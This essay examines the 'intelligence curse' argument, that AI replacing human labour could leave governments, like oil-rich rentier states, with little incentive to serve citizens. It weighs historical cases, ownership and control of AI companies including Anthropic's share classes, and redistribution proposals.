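Some governments, known as rentier states, already get most of their income from sources other than their citizens' work. Many suffer from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that lives on oil sales gains little from better schools, so it has little incentive to invest in them. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect, which they call the intelligence curse.

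One of Drago and Laine's examples, the Democratic Republic of Congo, is weak. The country has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, and about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But minerals still in the ground bring a government no income, and the World Bank, in the passage Drago and Laine quote, blames conflict, instability and authoritarian rule.

Drago and Laine also quote a more informative comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

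Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Rulers who faced a credible threat, as Oman's did, built welfare states to keep their people quiet. People can therefore have bargaining power even when the state does not need their work or taxes. Drago and Laine reply that such a ruler can return to repression once the danger has passed, and that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt hopeless. The second point is more serious, because rulers who did not fear revolt would not face the kind of pressure that worked in Oman.

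Norway is the usual counterexample. Its state fund, which invests the country's oil income, holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. If AI works the same way, established democracies have less to fear. But L Rudolf L notes that only about 13% of the world's people live in liberal democracies.

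Even Norway is only a partial test of whether democracy would survive if most people lost their economic value. Oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue, so the government still depends on workers and businesses for much of the rest. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can share a windfall fairly, but no country has yet combined a strong democracy with a population whose work is worth almost nothing.

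Unlike oil, AI will not run out, so governments would have less reason to develop other industries. AI could also replace soldiers and officials, whom oil states still need. On the other hand, oil income depends on scarcity. If AI developers compete hard, much of the gain will go to their customers, leaving less AI profit to fund a government.

Drago and Laine propose checking whether the curse is taking hold by watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. Oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's revenue and 30% of Norway's. If other revenue stayed the same, corporate tax receipts would have to grow 3.3-fold to reach Norway's share and 23-fold to reach Saudi Arabia's.

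### Whether AI will end the need for people

The argument holds only if AI and robots replace nearly all work, including physical work. Judging by the labour figures for 2026, this has not happened on a large scale. Drago and Laine expect office employers to stop hiring junior staff and then replace more senior staff, and they expect manual work to last until robots improve. They accept that regulation, unions and cautious managers could slow this down.

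Some jobs may survive because customers want a person to do them. Most parents would probably prefer a human teacher. Drago and Laine answer that the demand for teachers would remain but governments would lose their incentive to fund schools. This reply is partly circular, because it works only if voters have already lost their power, which is what Drago and Laine are trying to prove. A government that depends on parents' votes has a reason to fund schools whether or not the pupils will ever pay tax.

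In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out conflict. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, each change reinforces the next, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. But people also act on what they expect to happen, which is how a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. Workers who expect to be replaced may organise, strike or vote for restrictions while employers still need them.

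This is a good reason not to treat the outcome as inevitable, though Jedlička does not claim that resistance would succeed. L Rudolf L concludes from the same point about timing that people should secure lasting protections while they still have leverage.

### Savers, governments and rivals

Five companies owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but those companies have millions of shareholders, including people who save through pension funds. Wider share ownership gives more people a financial interest in AI profits, though shareholdings are very unequal. Marciniak (2026) warns in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that pension savers can bear the losses of an investment boom while the gains stay concentrated.

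Large investors' wealth may also grow faster than that of small investors. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's finding that the biggest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. Bigger funds can hire better managers and choose from more investments.

Ownership is secure only while a government enforces it. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* describes how revolutionaries took the nobility's capital by force. Modern governments have gentler methods, such as taxes, licences and price limits. Data centres are also hard to hide or move, so a government that controls the police and the courts can overrule even a very rich company.

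If it does, power moves to the state, and the benefit to ordinary people depends on whether they control the state. Defenders of the argument doubt that governments would redistribute much. L Rudolf L cites *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, which concludes that all large reductions in inequality followed total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemics. Governments competing for a lead in AI would also hesitate to take money from their own AI companies. This history is a reason to doubt that wealth will become equal, but a government can keep people comfortable and free without equalizing wealth.

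Rival companies limit one another's power too. According to Marciniak, market power becomes a form of private government when people need a service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it makes decisions and cannot effectively challenge those decisions. Competition between developers makes the provider easier to replace, but it does much less for people who have nothing to offer any of the competitors, just as centuries of fighting between feudal lords did not give their peasants a vote.

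Competition between countries makes domination by a single owner or country less likely, but it does not protect everyone else from neglect and could make that neglect worse. L Rudolf L worries that states which spend less on people and more on AI would outcompete more humane ones.

### Owning and controlling: the case of Anthropic

The share structure in Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 almost completely separates ownership from control, whereas the argument assumes that owners are in charge. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of shares, of which the public can buy only Class A.

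| Class | Holder | Financial stake | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | Yes | One per share, at most 49.9% in total |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% on most matters |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |
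| E | Employees | No | Only on certain protections |

Lichtenberg reports that the filing warns buyers of Class A shares that their votes will usually not affect the result. Selling more shares to the public would not change this, because new shares do not dilute the founders' 50.1%. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. The special share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at their company for 90 days.

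The founders' financial stake is much smaller than their voting power. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. Each of the seven founders has about 240 million, so together they own roughly 10%. *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026) put chief executive Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote.

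The founders do not control the board, however, because the trust elects most of the directors. The founders' share normally decides the remaining seats. Four of the trust's five seats are filled, so seven founders and four trustees can together choose the whole board. The trustees choose the people who supervise the managers, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that they have no authority over strategy or daily management.

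Controlling Anthropic does not mean owning the hardware it rents. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that the company's filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes in the company but can still influence it as suppliers.

Special voting shares are increasingly common. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. If this continues, millions of people could own shares in AI companies without gaining any say in how those companies use AI. Controlling a company also does not amount to controlling a country, since Anthropic's founders, for example, remain subject to laws they do not write.

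### Proposals to spread income, ownership and control

Taxes on capital are meant to stop owners from keeping most of the gains. Trammell and Ho (2026) note in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that redistribution could matter even if many well-paid jobs remain. A government could instead tax computing power, which is easier to count than profits. Companies might then build their data centres abroad, and the tax would also fall on useful work that replaces no workers, such as medical research.

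The deeper weakness of both taxes is that they give people an income but no bargaining power, so the payments would last only as long as voters could insist on them. A government that relies on AI taxes for its revenue is also what Drago and Laine fear.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed broader ownership in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Each year, large American companies would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares to a national fund, and landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash. The fund would distribute the shares and cash to all adults. Altman estimated that each adult would receive about $13,500 a year within a decade. If companies issued new shares to pay the tax and nobody sold them, citizens would gain about 22% of each company after ten years and half after 28.

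This proposal challenges the premise that only a few people will own AI capital. But people who need money may sell their shares, and Anthropic's structure shows that a share may give its owner little influence. To spread control, the law would also have to give the new shares meaningful voting power.

A windfall commitment is a company's advance promise to give away part of any enormous profit. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed one in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), with obligations that could begin when a company's profits reach a set fraction of world output. A threshold of 1% would be more than $1 trillion a year, about four times Nvidia's latest quarterly profit on an annual basis. Companies may sign readily because they do not expect to pay, but a company that did become so profitable would have a strong reason to escape the commitment. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns,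 and Drago and Laine observe that by 2025 it was already moving to remove such limits. A company that kept its promise would still control where the money went.

Public ownership would go further: the state would own shares in AI companies or own AI systems itself. Norway's sovereign wealth fund is an encouraging model for sharing the income. The main objection is that public ownership gives economic power to those who already hold political power. Citizens of a well-run democracy could benefit, but in a country like Equatorial Guinea the ruler would gain another source of income that does not depend on the people.

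Other proposals try to keep people useful. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that assists workers and answers to individual users, so that people can still earn a living and compete with established companies. But employers will choose full automation wherever it is cheaper. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argues that stopping them would take unprecedented coordination and far more restrictive rules than preventing the development of AI capable of replacing workers.

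Limits on development would therefore address the problem before AI can replace most workers. They would also delay medical and scientific benefits, and a country that accepted limits would need confidence that its rivals had done the same. Strict enforcement could itself concentrate power, because some authority would have to decide who may use large amounts of computing and for what.
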